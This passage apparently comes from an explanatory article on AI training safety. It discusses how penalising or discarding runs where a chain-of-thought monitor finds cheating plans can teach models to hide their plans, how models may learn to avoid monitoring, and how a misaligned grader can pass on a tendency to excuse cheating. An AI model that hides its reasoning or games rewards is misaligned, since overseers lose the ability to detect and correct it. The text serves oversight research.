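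Developers also can't use the monitor's findings entirely freely. If they penalise every attempt in which the monitor finds a plan to cheat, the reasoning affects the reward again, just as if the grader had read it. Repeatedly discarding training runs in which the monitor finds such plans creates a weaker form of the same pressure. Some of the remaining runs will be honest, but others may have produced models that don't write their plans down. METR raises a similar concern about models that get better at avoiding the monitoring system over successive rounds of training.

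A model used as a grader can also pass its faults on to the next generation. If a model with a hidden tendency to excuse cheating grades its successor, training may strengthen that tendency in the successor, even though the successor has no access to the grader. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, describes a further recommendation in OpenAI's guidelines, that developers should be able to identify everything a misaligned model was used for, including grading and producing training data, so that they can remove the effects of its output where necessary. For grades, this may mean repeating the training, because developers can't easily remove a bad grade's influence from the weights.
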